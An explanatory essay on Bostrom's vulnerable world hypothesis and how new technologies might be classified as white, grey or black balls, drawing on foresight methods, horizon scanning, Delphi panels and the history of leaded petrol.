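# Classifying New Technologies as White, Grey or Black Balls: Foresight and Governance

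## The urn of inventions and its three colours

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (working paper 2018, published in *Global Policy* in 2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention, and its colour represents its effect on the civilisation that draws it. People can take balls out but cannot put them back, because nobody can un-invent something.

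White balls are beneficial technologies. Grey balls come in various shades, and Bostrom describes them as "moderately harmful ones and mixed blessings". A black ball is "a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". On his account most of the balls so far have been white, a good many have been some shade of grey, and none has been black, for which he thanks luck and not anybody's wisdom. He judges the sum of it all to be overwhelmingly good for people. (For animals he is less sure, given factory farming.)

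By definition, a black ball destroys the civilisation "that invents it". European ships and weapons were a black-ball event for many indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, but those peoples had not invented them, so the case does not show a civilisation destroying itself. The phrase "by default" means that a black ball destroys its inventors if the world stays organised roughly as it is now, so a differently organised world might survive it. *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a shorter version by Bostrom and van der Merwe for the magazine Aeon, drops "or by default" and keeps only "invariably". The longer wording is better to use because both versions discuss how a civilisation might survive a black ball.

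The Aeon essay also changes the meaning of grey, to "a mix of good and bad, whose net effect is difficult to estimate". In 2019 a grey ball was a technology that did moderate harm or had mixed effects, and the 2021 definition adds uncertainty about the net effect. Anyone who labels a technology grey should say which meaning they intend, because more evidence can resolve that uncertainty but won't reduce a harm that is already understood.

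People worried about dangerous technologies before Bostrom described the urn. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen says that many authors had discussed the idea before Bostrom, but that he knows of no earlier in-depth analysis.

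### Easy nukes

Bostrom illustrates a black ball with an alternative history of nuclear physics. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech in which Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

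If Szilard keeps his reasons to himself, he will not persuade many colleagues to stop publishing, but if he explains them, he spreads the knowledge. In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard does about as well as he could hope. He convinces Einstein, they write to President Roosevelt, and the government bans nuclear physics outside secure facilities. The ban still fails. Officials cannot defend it in public without creating an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Physicists shut out of their field try to guess the secret, and some guess right. Somebody publishes it in protest, a spy carries it abroad, or foreign scientists discover it independently.

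If many people each have some independent chance of releasing a secret, the chance that at least one does approaches certainty as their number grows. With 300 people and a 1 per cent chance each, that chance is about 95 per cent.

The government could instead try to remove the ingredients. After a few cities had been destroyed, there might be political support for banning glass and seizing batteries and magnets, enforced through informers, house raids and on-the-spot executions. But pieces of glass would remain scattered across the landscape for years, and many more cities would be destroyed. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies split into factions and fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build another bomb, but the knowledge of how to make one survives and is available to anyone who rebuilds.

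In this scenario, a few hundred people who would each destroy one city are enough to destroy civilisation, even without coordinating. Their motives could be ideology, extortion, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom finds it plausible that a population of billions includes that many such people.

Unlike the imaginary ones, real nuclear weapons need fissile material that is hard to make. As a result, only nine states have the bomb, no non-state group is believed to have had one, and no country has used one in war since Nagasaki. "We pulled out a gray ball that time," Bostrom writes. The margin was narrower than the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, might suggest, because the obstacle is the material and the energy itself is cheap. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices, and that an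 American B83 bomb costs about $8,000 per kilotonne.

A grey ball can still be very dangerous. The two superpowers held some 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak of the Cold War. Bostrom cites Lundgren's estimate, based on a record of near misses, that they had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also cites scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the danger was always very low. If Lundgren is right, nuclear weapons are labelled grey as much because of how events turned out as because of the weapons themselves. The label on any technology is also provisional while the technology is still in use. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) counts 81 years since Hiroshima without another use in war, asks whether anyone expects a thousand more, and regards the threat as only partly dealt with.

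### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's precise version runs as follows. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is his name for a world order with three features, all of which the present one has:

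1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems or protect global commons, particularly where vital national security interests are involved.
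3. Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, for money, power, status or comfort, and a few actors would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

If nuclear weapons were easy to make, as in the paper's "easy nukes" scenario, disaster would follow because policing is too weak to stop the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would cause mass destruction even if it badly harmed them too. The paper also describes vulnerabilities that arise from accidents, or from the incentives of states or whole populations.

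Bostrom also defines "devastation", as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or as a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of the world's population is now about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by at most about 15 per cent, by Bostrom's figures, and most of that loss was recovered in a few years.

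Bostrom mentions a version of the hypothesis that sets the threshold at human extinction, but he chooses a lower one. He wants to know whether the dangers of the present order are bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to changing it drastically. A threshold as high as extinction isn't necessary for this argument, since somebody who distrusts government surveillance might still accept much more of it to prevent the destruction of whole regions.

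Bostrom defines a black ball in terms of destroying a civilisation, but in the rest of the paper he applies the lower threshold and counts any technology as black if it makes devastation extremely likely. The words "at least as bad as" also cover harms that death tolls and GDP don't measure, such as a lasting worldwide tyranny, though someone then has to argue that the harm is that bad.

Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen supports that caution with the case of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy and predicted, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. His prediction was sensible for someone who didn't know the new physics. Nielsen also describes an opposite position, the "Friendly World Hypothesis",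 which holds that civilisation-ending capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to be found, and he supposes a continuum of positions between the two. By 2026 he preferred to ask how vulnerable the world is, and to treat the answer as changing with technology and institutions. We can ask whether a particular technology is a black ball without first settling how many others are.

Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, to include scientific ideas, institutional designs, organisational techniques, ideologies and memes as well as machines. A new way of running a criminal enterprise could therefore in principle be a black ball, and a search confined to laboratories and patents would miss it.

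The hypothesis implies that a ball's colour depends on the world as well as on the invention. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. In his "easy nukes" scenario, the danger begins with the discovery and ends if people find an affordable way to stop the explosions from doing unacceptable damage. If no such protection is possible, the world stays vulnerable unless the technology itself is lost. Nielsen makes a similar point about pathogens, whose ability to cause a pandemic depends on the immunity of the people they reach. A label is therefore incomplete without a date and some account of the defences in place at the time.

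### Seeing a colour before the draw

Taken literally, the urn metaphor makes it impossible to classify a technology in advance, because the balls feel alike until they are drawn, and by then it is too late. Bostrom faces this problem when he recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. He concedes that this advice makes little sense if every colour is a complete surprise, so he modifies the metaphor.

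Bostrom gives the balls textures and supposes that texture correlates with colour, so people can get clues about a ball's colour before they draw it. One of his examples is laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium. Any process that yields weapons-grade material with less energy or a smaller plant weakens the barrier that kept nuclear weapons grey, and people can see this before anyone has perfected the process. He also ties some of the balls together with strings or elastic bands, so that pulling one out drags out others. DNA synthesis machines, for example, are useful in themselves but would directly help people who want to make something worse, and an assessment of the machines alone would miss this.

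The urn is also tubular, meaning that some technologies have to come before others. No society is likely to use jet planes and flint axes together. We can therefore limit the search to technologies within reach, and timing can matter even if every ball eventually comes out. Bostrom also replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors who scuffle for "gold and glory, and citations", so one researcher who holds back does not keep a ball in the urn. He argues that holding back can still matter. Scientists would be wasting time and money if their work made no difference to when a discovery arrived, so those whose work is worthwhile can delay a discovery by holding back. Even a month's delay can matter if the danger accrues month by month until a defence exists.

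He does not say how closely texture tracks colour, and the usefulness of the exercise depends on it. The early history of nuclear weapons offers evidence both ways. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, calculated that it would not, and were right. In 1954 American weapons scientists expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, and got 15, because a form of lithium they had taken to be inert contributed to the reaction. Nielsen also describes an imaginary planet where the texture would become perceptible only just before the colour. It has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains under a thin inert coating, and fire is practically unknown there. Its inhabitants would need a good deal of chemistry before they could suspect that a little oxygen and a strong spark might burn the surface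 of their world, and by then starting the fire would be trivial.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks Bostrom should have revised the urn model further, because his paper still treats invention as essentially random. Ćirković proposes to look into the urn by mapping the "tech tree", the structure of which technologies lead to which. He compares this to the knowledge of a good car mechanic, who knows what the groups of parts do and which of them tend to fail, without having memorised the manual for every part. He considers the objection that the space of technologies is far too complex to map, and that a technology nobody has predicted probably has only weak links to present knowledge. He replies that experts have often declared feasible things impossible, such as learning what distant stars are made of, and that the burden of proof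 lies with the sceptic. He grants that this does not show the problem can be solved. The comparison also makes the task look easier than it is, since mechanics learn from cars that have already broken down, and we have no examples of civilisations that drew a black ball.

Foresight is the structured study of possible futures to guide present decisions. In the changed urn, this means feeling for textures and following the elastic bands. It does not require predicting which future will happen. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe the anticipatory side of responsible innovation, a movement in research policy, as "exploring possibilities (not making predictions)".

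In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, set out the Collingridge dilemma, a difficulty for even good foresight. Early in a technology's life people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become expensive and slow. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), a collection of short essays, quotes his summary of the first half: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen."

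Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that the many people who cite it tend to skip them. They include keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate error, managing entrenchment and reducing the dogmatism of experts. Much of this advice amounts to making mistakes easier to correct. That suits grey balls, where a city or a country can try something, see the damage and change course. A black ball may leave no chance to correct the first mistake, so the late stage of the dilemma, when the harms are clear and control is difficult but still possible, may never come. Collingridge also suggested that people who lack working knowledge of a technology may know something about similar decisions, and that may be enough to avoid the big mistakes. This suggestion still applies to black balls.

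## Describing a technology so that it can be classified

A technology's colour depends on the society that has it and on the date, so an assessor should describe the circumstances before choosing a label. The description needs four parts:

1. The capability, meaning what people can do with the technology that they could not do before.
2. The users, meaning who can obtain it and operate it, and what they stand to gain.
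3. The protection, meaning the defences, laws and habits that already limit the harm.
4. The people whose fate counts.

Fire, as Nielsen points out, is much easier to deal with where people have fire-retardant materials, fire brigades and building laws.

The assessor also has to decide how broadly to define the capability. Nielsen notes that governments ban leaded petrol and asbestos but not the basic research that made them possible. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, observes that if a nuclear war killed billions, quantum mechanics would turn out to have been a black ball, though nobody could have predicted this at the time. It is more useful to label a capability that is close to use, such as enriching uranium in a small plant, and to record separately which research leads to it.

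### Ocean-going ships as a test

The European ships that Bostrom treats as a possible black-ball event for indigenous peoples are a good test of this description. The ships could carry armed people across an ocean and keep them supplied. Their users were a few European states and their trading companies, which gained land and goods. The peoples they reached had no comparable ships or guns to protect them, and no immunity to the diseases the crews carried.

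A technology's colour also depends on whose fate counts. The ships that reached Tasmania were white or light grey for the English but black for the Tasmanians. The colour depends on the date too, since earlier ships could only follow the coast of Europe and were no danger to Tasmania.

A technology could wipe out a small people without coming near Bostrom's threshold for devastation, 15 per cent of the world's population. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* lists mass killings that also fell below this threshold, though their causes were political. The Thirty Years War killed nearly half the population of the Holy Roman Empire, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. With a single global label, "grey" could mean either mild harm to everybody or the end of a particular people. It therefore seems sensible to give each technology two labels, one for civilisation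 as a whole and one for the group that would suffer most.

### Type 1: could a few people cause mass destruction?

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability, and an assessor can turn each into a question about a candidate technology. In type 1, which he illustrates with "easy nukes", a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people willing to cause mass destruction, the "apocalyptic residual", make devastation extremely likely.

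Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this residual. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If 1 per cent of them have the means to use the technology, 80 remain. Whether 80 is too many depends on how much harm each can do. To reach the threshold of 1.2 billion deaths, they would have to kill an average of 15 million people each. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of access.

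| Share of the 8,000 with the means | People able and willing | Deaths each must cause to reach 1.2 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 8,000 | 150,000 |
| 10% | 800 | 1.5 million |
| 1% | 80 | 15 million |
| 0.1% | 8 | 150 million |
| 0.0125% | 1 | 1.2 billion |

The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still count as a civilisational vulnerability. Bostrom compares two equally difficult scenarios. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same team needs a year to produce a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. He thinks the bomb might not quite amount to a civilisational vulnerability, but the agent would.

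For example, the 80 people from the calculation above could form at most 16 teams of five. If each team built a bomb every year and each bomb killed 100,000 people, 1.6 million people would die each year, and it would take 750 years to reach the threshold. With the biological agent, a single success would be enough, and if each team had a one in ten chance, the chance that at least one of the 16 succeeded would be about 81 per cent.

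These numbers are rough, because one in a million is Bostrom's guess and 1 per cent is an assumption made for the example. Multiplying them also assumes that dangerous people are as likely as anyone else to have the means. They may be more likely to have them, because they look for them. Bostrom mentions the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons. But if laboratories screen their staff, dangerous people may be less likely to have the means. Access also usually widens as a technology matures, so a technique that only a few specialists can manage this year may need a darker label in ten years.

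An error in the estimated number of willing people changes the risk only slightly. Bostrom estimates that halving this number would cut type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be. If it could let an average person kill anywhere from one million people to all 8 billion, with each order of magnitude equally likely, the range covers 3.9 orders of magnitude. Halving the number of willing people doubles the deaths each must cause to reach the same total, which is a shift of 0.3 orders of magnitude, or about 8 per cent of the range. An assessor with limited time will usually learn more by studying how much harm one user could do than by refining this number.

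### Type 2a: would powerful actors gain from destruction?

In type 2a, a few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. The danger comes from incentives that would lead an ordinary government to act. Rare motives hardly matter because there are so few actors. If only one actor in a million would ever choose to launch a nuclear attack, nine nuclear states would not be very alarming.

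Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s each superpower could have absorbed a nuclear attack and still retaliated, and many strategists believe that this kept the Cold War stable. Missile submarines helped greatly, because an attacker could not expect to find them all. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track, one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a much wider area, and nobody could detect a launch in time to respond. Whichever side struck first would then have destroyed the other and survived fairly well. Two governments that wanted peace might still have gone to war out of fear. He also imagines technologies that would make conquest profitable, perhaps by raising the value of farmland or raw materials.

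In this example, a sensor that finds submarines kills nobody and looks defensive, but it would turn nuclear weapons a darker colour. The assessor should so ask how a technology affects the balance between existing weapons. Governments' beliefs about that balance also matter. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that American forces could once locate every Soviet submarine, in port or at sea. If so, the protection was weaker than most people thought, and it may have helped to keep the peace mainly because people believed in it.

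### Type 2b: could many small harms add up?

In type 2b no single actor can devastate anything. A great many people each have a reason to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming". He supposes that the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that the world faced warming of 15 or 20°C where the usual forecast is about 3°C. Fossil fuels might also have been cheaper and more abundant, and clean energy harder to develop. The damage might have stayed hidden for decades while the gases built up. (He admits that complex life would probably not have evolved on a planet so sensitive to carbon dioxide, and suggests that an industrial gas such as a CFC would make a less remote example.)

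To show how little temptation this requires, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it X per cent of their annual income, but devastates civilisation if half the world's population takes it. Few people would take it if X were zero, but he thinks a small X, perhaps below 1 per cent, would tempt half of humanity. For somebody who earns $20,000 a year, that is less than $200.

His evidence, which is rather indirect, is how little most people give to global charity. He notes that people may sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good. Even so, a large moral improvement would help less than one might hope. If people became twice as altruistic and the critical X rose from 1 to 2 per cent, that would prevent disaster only where the private gain falls between 1 and 2 per cent. The assessor needs to know what each user saves and how many users it takes to cause the disaster,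 for a cheap and convenient product as much as for a weapon.

### Type 0: could everyone mean well and still cause a disaster?

A type 0 technology carries a hidden risk, and by default, discovering the technology leads people to devastate civilisation by accident. Bostrom introduces the type with a scenario he calls "Castle Bravissimo", in which physicists miscalculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, instead of miscalculating Castle Bravo's yield as they did in reality. As a result, the first nuclear test, in 1945, ends life on Earth.

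Bostrom then explains why this example does not quite fit. If the calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and settling the matter would have taken another ten years, the project's leaders would presumably have wanted the world to wait. But they would also have feared that Hitler would not wait, and might have gone ahead. (According to Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, Heisenberg did discuss a runaway reaction with Hitler, which may have cooled Hitler's interest in the bomb.) The explosion would still have been an accident, but the case would be type 2a with an uncertain harm, because rivalry would have driven people to take the risk.

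Bostrom therefore counts a case as type 0 only if the main actors would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the costs. His cleaner example is "surprising strangelets", in which a particle physics experiment sets off a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but Bostrom thinks a hidden flaw in the calculation is far more likely than extraordinary bad luck. He says even this example is not perfectly clean, because competition for national prestige helps to fund such experiments.

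The assessor can apply the condition by asking whether the developers would stop if all their rivals agreed to stop. If they would, the problem is at least partly one of coordination, and better calculations alone won't solve it.

### Three kinds of grey

A technology that fails all four tests for devastation may still be grey, and people use that word for at least three different situations.

Some technologies, such as ransomware, mainly do harm, but on a scale that civilisation can survive. Bostrom mentions hackers who have disabled vital city services for money, and others who seem to act from ideology or curiosity. The assessor needs to estimate how large the harm is and whether it is growing.

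With other technologies, users cannot easily get the benefit without the harm. Burning coal, for example, produces useful heat and carbon dioxide in the same reaction. An assessor of such a technology has to compare the benefits with the harms and say who receives each, because the benefits can be greater overall even when one group receives only harm.

In the remaining group, whether a technology does more good or harm depends mostly on the rules. Bostrom suggests that countries could have a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. Researchers would still get DNA made with the same chemistry, but far fewer people could make something dangerous unobserved. A technology belongs to this group if changing the rules would change whether it does more good or harm, and its label should then state which rules were assumed.

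Whether a technology is a black ball also depends on the rules in place, but far more would have to change for it to stop being one. Existing governments could license DNA synthesis companies through ordinary legislation, but such legislation would not help against "easy nukes".

### Leaded petrol, a ball that darkened

In the early 1920s General Motors and its subsidiaries began to promote tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that stopped engines from knocking. It worked and could easily have passed for a white ball, but there were warnings almost at once. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) describes how workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, developed acute neurological and psychiatric symptoms. Of those affected, 80 per cent had convulsions and five died. Production paused briefly and then resumed.

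In April 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that poisoning from leaded petrol would develop slowly and unnoticed. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his warning that it would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens".

He was largely right. Doctors had recognised severe lead poisoning for centuries, but *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing evidence that fairly low exposure reduces IQ to 1979. The lead industry's main association disputed the research of the 1970s and, according to *Did the elimination of lead from petrol reduce crime in the USA*, maintained that only very high blood levels did harm and that the body could efficiently excrete lead because it was a "natural" substance. From 1975, before the dispute was settled, American regulators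 required the removal of lead from petrol, partly because lead poisoned children and partly because it destroyed the catalytic converters that new cars had to carry.

By then leaded petrol had done enormous harm. Chen, Gazze and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, put its total lead emissions at more than nine million tonnes. They conclude that in the 1970s and 1980s at least half of the world's people had blood lead levels that would prompt action today. McFarland and colleagues, cited in *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*, estimate that the living population of the United States lost about 824 million IQ points in total to this exposure.

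Removing lead from petrol helped quickly. Angrand and colleagues report that average blood lead in the United States fell by more than 90 per cent between 1976 and 1995, though bans on lead in household paint and plumbing probably contributed. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. But the metal persists in the environment, and Chen and colleagues report that lead from old petrol still makes up some 30 to 40 per cent of the lead in London's airborne particles.

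The additive was the same compound in 1925 and 1975, but the evidence had changed and the quantity had grown as hundreds of millions of cars came to burn it. An assessor in 1925 could not have known about the IQ studies, but could have described the users (potentially every motorist), the protection (almost none) and the people at risk (anyone who breathed near a road). That description already has the structure of type 2b, because many small releases of a known poison add up.

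Leaded petrol still falls well short of Bostrom's threshold for a black ball. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.9 million deaths a year from lead from all sources, which is about 0.01 per cent of the world's population. Many people mistook this very dark grey ball for a white one. When somebody calls a new technology white, it is worth asking how thoroughly anyone has looked for harm.

### Each draw changes the other balls

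Critics of the urn model object that a ball's colour can change before it is drawn, depending on what has already been invented. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that "easy nukes" would never have made the world vulnerable if people had first invented protection against nuclear blasts. Cheap, effective vaccines and better protective equipment could likewise stop engineered diseases from making the world vulnerable. Earlier work can also make a later technology more dangerous, since research into cheaper vaccine production may make pathogens easier to produce.

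This is a good objection to treating colours as fixed, and Bostrom partly accepts it when he describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. The essay goes further and concludes that humanity should draw many balls at once, so that the antidote is more likely to arrive before the danger or with it. That conclusion holds only if every black ball has an antidote. The essay considers this almost certain because it estimates that there is at most about one black ball for every 500 million white ones. However, a large number of useful inventions does not show that any of them protects against a particular danger, and Bostrom allows for cases where destruction keeps the advantage even when technology is fully developed. An assessor who expects an antidote to justify a lighter label should name the antidote and estimate when it will be ready.

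### Fragility without a black ball

David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) adds a fifth vulnerability to Bostrom's four, in which white and grey balls accumulate until the whole system is fragile enough to collapse. Classifying technologies one at a time could miss this vulnerability. If Manheim is right, proving that the urn contains no black ball would not make the world safe. Bostrom's precise statement of his hypothesis refers to "a set of capabilities", so a combination of harmless-looking technologies could satisfy it.

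If a system needs all of its components to work, and component i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the chance that the system fails is 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ). With ten components that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, this is about 10 per cent. With a hundred such components it is about 63 per cent, although each component is as reliable as before.

Manheim compares family farms of the past with modern farms. A family farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and if something failed, the farmer could often borrow from a neighbour who didn't have the same problem. A modern farm may depend on satellite positioning, specialised chips and software on distant servers. If the servers go down, a dairy farm may not know what feed it has in stock, and every farm that uses the same service has the problem on the same day. Such shared dependencies are hard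 to see. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down.

Firms have little reason to fix this on their own. A company can lose no more than its own value when it fails, while the damage spreads to others, so it spends less on resilience than society would want. Manheim compares this to climate change, which makes it similar to type 2b. Moderate spending can even make matters worse, because if failures become rarer, people build more on top of the system before it next breaks.

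Manheim needs three more conditions to get from there to the collapse of civilisation. People must be unable to go back to simpler systems because the old equipment and skills have gone. Failures must be rare enough for systems to become too complex for anyone to repair. And one failure must set off others, or many systems must share a weak point. He offers evidence that each of these happens on a limited scale, but none that they have occurred together globally, and he thinks the risk to farming is probably not yet critical. His formula also leaves out substitutes and repairs, which keep most real systems going. He himself discusses computer networks as a counterexample, since engineers designed them to keep working when parts fail. He would count the hypothesis as refuted if new technologies tended to make all critical systems more robust, if resources became so abundant that backups were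 easy to provide, or if people became good at spotting weak points in advance.

It seems fair to treat the mechanism as real but inevitable collapse as unproven. An assessor therefore also needs to ask what will come to depend on the technology and what people could fall back on if it stopped, since the four types don't cover this. The answer may be alarming even if the technology has never hurt anybody.

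Whether a technology crosses the threshold for "black" depends on context, but the label still works if the circumstances are stated. One commenter in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, an online discussion of the paper, rejects the colours altogether and writes that "there is only gray", because technologies do not exist free of context. But the question of whether 80 people could each kill 15 million under present policing has an answer, even if the same invention would be harmless in a different century. The label also separates disasters that civilisation might not recover from and those it could survive and learn from. "White" is the label to trust least, because undiscovered harms or whatever people later build around the technology could make it wrong.

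## Searching for technologies that matter, and how well the search works

An assessor can only describe a technology that somebody has already thought of. Horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later, finds technologies to assess. Governments and research bodies do a lot of it. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* draws on 129 scanning exercises from 2020 to 2025, and Fraunhofer ISI's *Scan of scans*, a project that contributed to it, gathered 64 publicly available ones.

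*Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2024) describes the usual steps in a horizon scan. People set the scope, gather signals, sort them, ask experts to choose among them and pass the result to somebody who can use it. Groups often build scenarios, which describe several plausible futures, before the result is used in a decision. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland draw much of their experience from wildlife conservation, where a panel has scanned for emerging issues every year since 2009. BES-Net's *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* reports 15 such issues, including new AI tools and shifts in global food demand.

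### Scope and time horizon

Bostrom counts ideologies and ways of organising people as technologies, which is a reason to search widely, but wide searches soon become unmanageable. The US Forest Service set out to scan "natural resources and the environment", found in a trial run that this was too broad, and narrowed the subject to forests. The Day Review, which looked at scanning in the British government, also recommended specific areas because they get more uptake than broad topics. A sensible compromise is to run several narrow searches and make somebody responsible for the gaps between them.

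Looking further ahead leaves more time to act, but the evidence is thinner and officials have more urgent things to do. The Day Review nevertheless called for scans to look beyond parliamentary terms. In *Anticipatory Methods for the Emergence of Radically New Technologies*, van Veen and Ortt (2026) argue that the choice of method should depend on the kind of uncertainty, and that a time horizon is meaningful only for some kinds. They say forecasting works when the uncertainty is mostly a lack of knowledge, and otherwise favour methods that explore several plausible futures.

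Scanners also have to decide whether to look for new issues or watch known ones, which Wintle and colleagues call exploratory and issue-centred scanning. Issue-centred scanning suits a technology already suspected of being dangerous, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), because scanners know which laboratory results would bring it closer. But issue-centred scanning alone would miss new issues, so some exploratory scanning has to continue.

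### Gathering and sorting signals

A signal might be an early scientific paper, a patent, a conference talk or a post on social media. People who search by hand can find unpublished research and material that never reaches the internet, but they are slow and tend to find what already interests them. Software gets through far more text, but it misses whatever is secret, behind a paywall or not yet online. Most automated searches also depend on keywords, and Wintle and colleagues point out that searching this way "requires some idea of what you are looking for". This is a serious weakness in a search for black balls. A keyword search in 1932 could not have found the nuclear chain reaction, because nobody had thought of it yet.

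The scanners then label each signal by relevance, credibility and field of origin, and group related ones. They must also decide which issues to prioritise. If they wait for more evidence, they will raise few false alarms but may notice a black ball late. Wintle and colleagues therefore include "wild cards", issues whose consequences could be so severe that they deserve immediate attention, even with little evidence or a low probability.

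### Asking experts in rounds

Ted Gordon, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed the Delphi method in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, with the US Air Force. Experts answer a structured questionnaire anonymously. The organisers then show them the group's answers and repeat the questions, often only once. In *Technology Foresight for Public Funding of Innovation*, a handbook for the European Commission, Dannemand Andersen, Bevolo and Ilevbare (2023) say this can build consensus or clarify disagreements. Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous professor, and lets the professor change position without embarrassment.

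The conservation panel uses a variant that also includes a meeting:

1. About 25 experts read widely for several months, and each of them anonymously submits two to five issues.
2. Everybody scores the issues for a combination of novelty, plausibility and possible impact.
3. The organisers keep about twice as many issues as they want in the end.
4. Each expert investigates about five of these, never their own and usually outside their own subject, so that at least two or three people check every issue.
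5. The group meets, discusses each issue without knowing who proposed it, and scores again individually. The top 15 go into the published list.

The organisers deliberately give issues to non-specialists. They hope outsiders will have fewer preconceptions, and they expect the specialists to contribute what they know at the meeting anyway.

Panels tend to drift towards important issues that everybody already knows. To prevent this, the organisers can ask each member whether they have heard of an issue and remove the familiar ones. That makes sense when the aim is novelty, but anyone sorting technologies by colour should move the familiar ones to a second list instead, because a well-known danger may still be the worst one.

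A panel can also be much larger. For a Korean government study of technologies up to 2045, 2,147 experts answered the first round and 1,617 the second. They judged how important each of 241 future technologies would be, what year it would arrive and which government policies it would need. A panel of that size can cover every field, but its members can't debate their answers in person.

Organisers often find experts by asking a few to nominate others. This reaches knowledgeable people quickly, though they may share the opinions of those who nominated them. An open call brings in more outsiders, but also more people who know little about the subject. Dannemand Andersen and colleagues warn that over-optimism among experts is well documented, and recommend choosing people with varied expertise and backgrounds to reduce it.

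An average score can hide one person's warning. Suppose 25 people rate the possible harm of a technology from 0 to 10. If 24 of them give it a 3 and one gives it a 10, the average is 3.28, barely higher than if everyone had given it a 3. The person who gave the 10 may be a crank, or may be the only one who has understood the problem. The organisers should publish the spread of the scores as well as the average, and ask the outlier for reasons.

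### Scenarios, and passing the results on

A ranked list does not show what the technologies would do. Dannemand Andersen and colleagues include scenario planning with stress testing among their methods. A group describes several distinct futures and checks whether a strategy would work in each. An assessor can test a label the same way, for example by imagining cheap DNA synthesis with and without strict licensing and checking whether the label changes.

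A single forecast is easier to plan around than a set of scenarios. It is also easier to check later, because a set of scenarios covers several outcomes and is hard to prove wrong. But a group that has worked through four possible futures is less likely to rely entirely on one.

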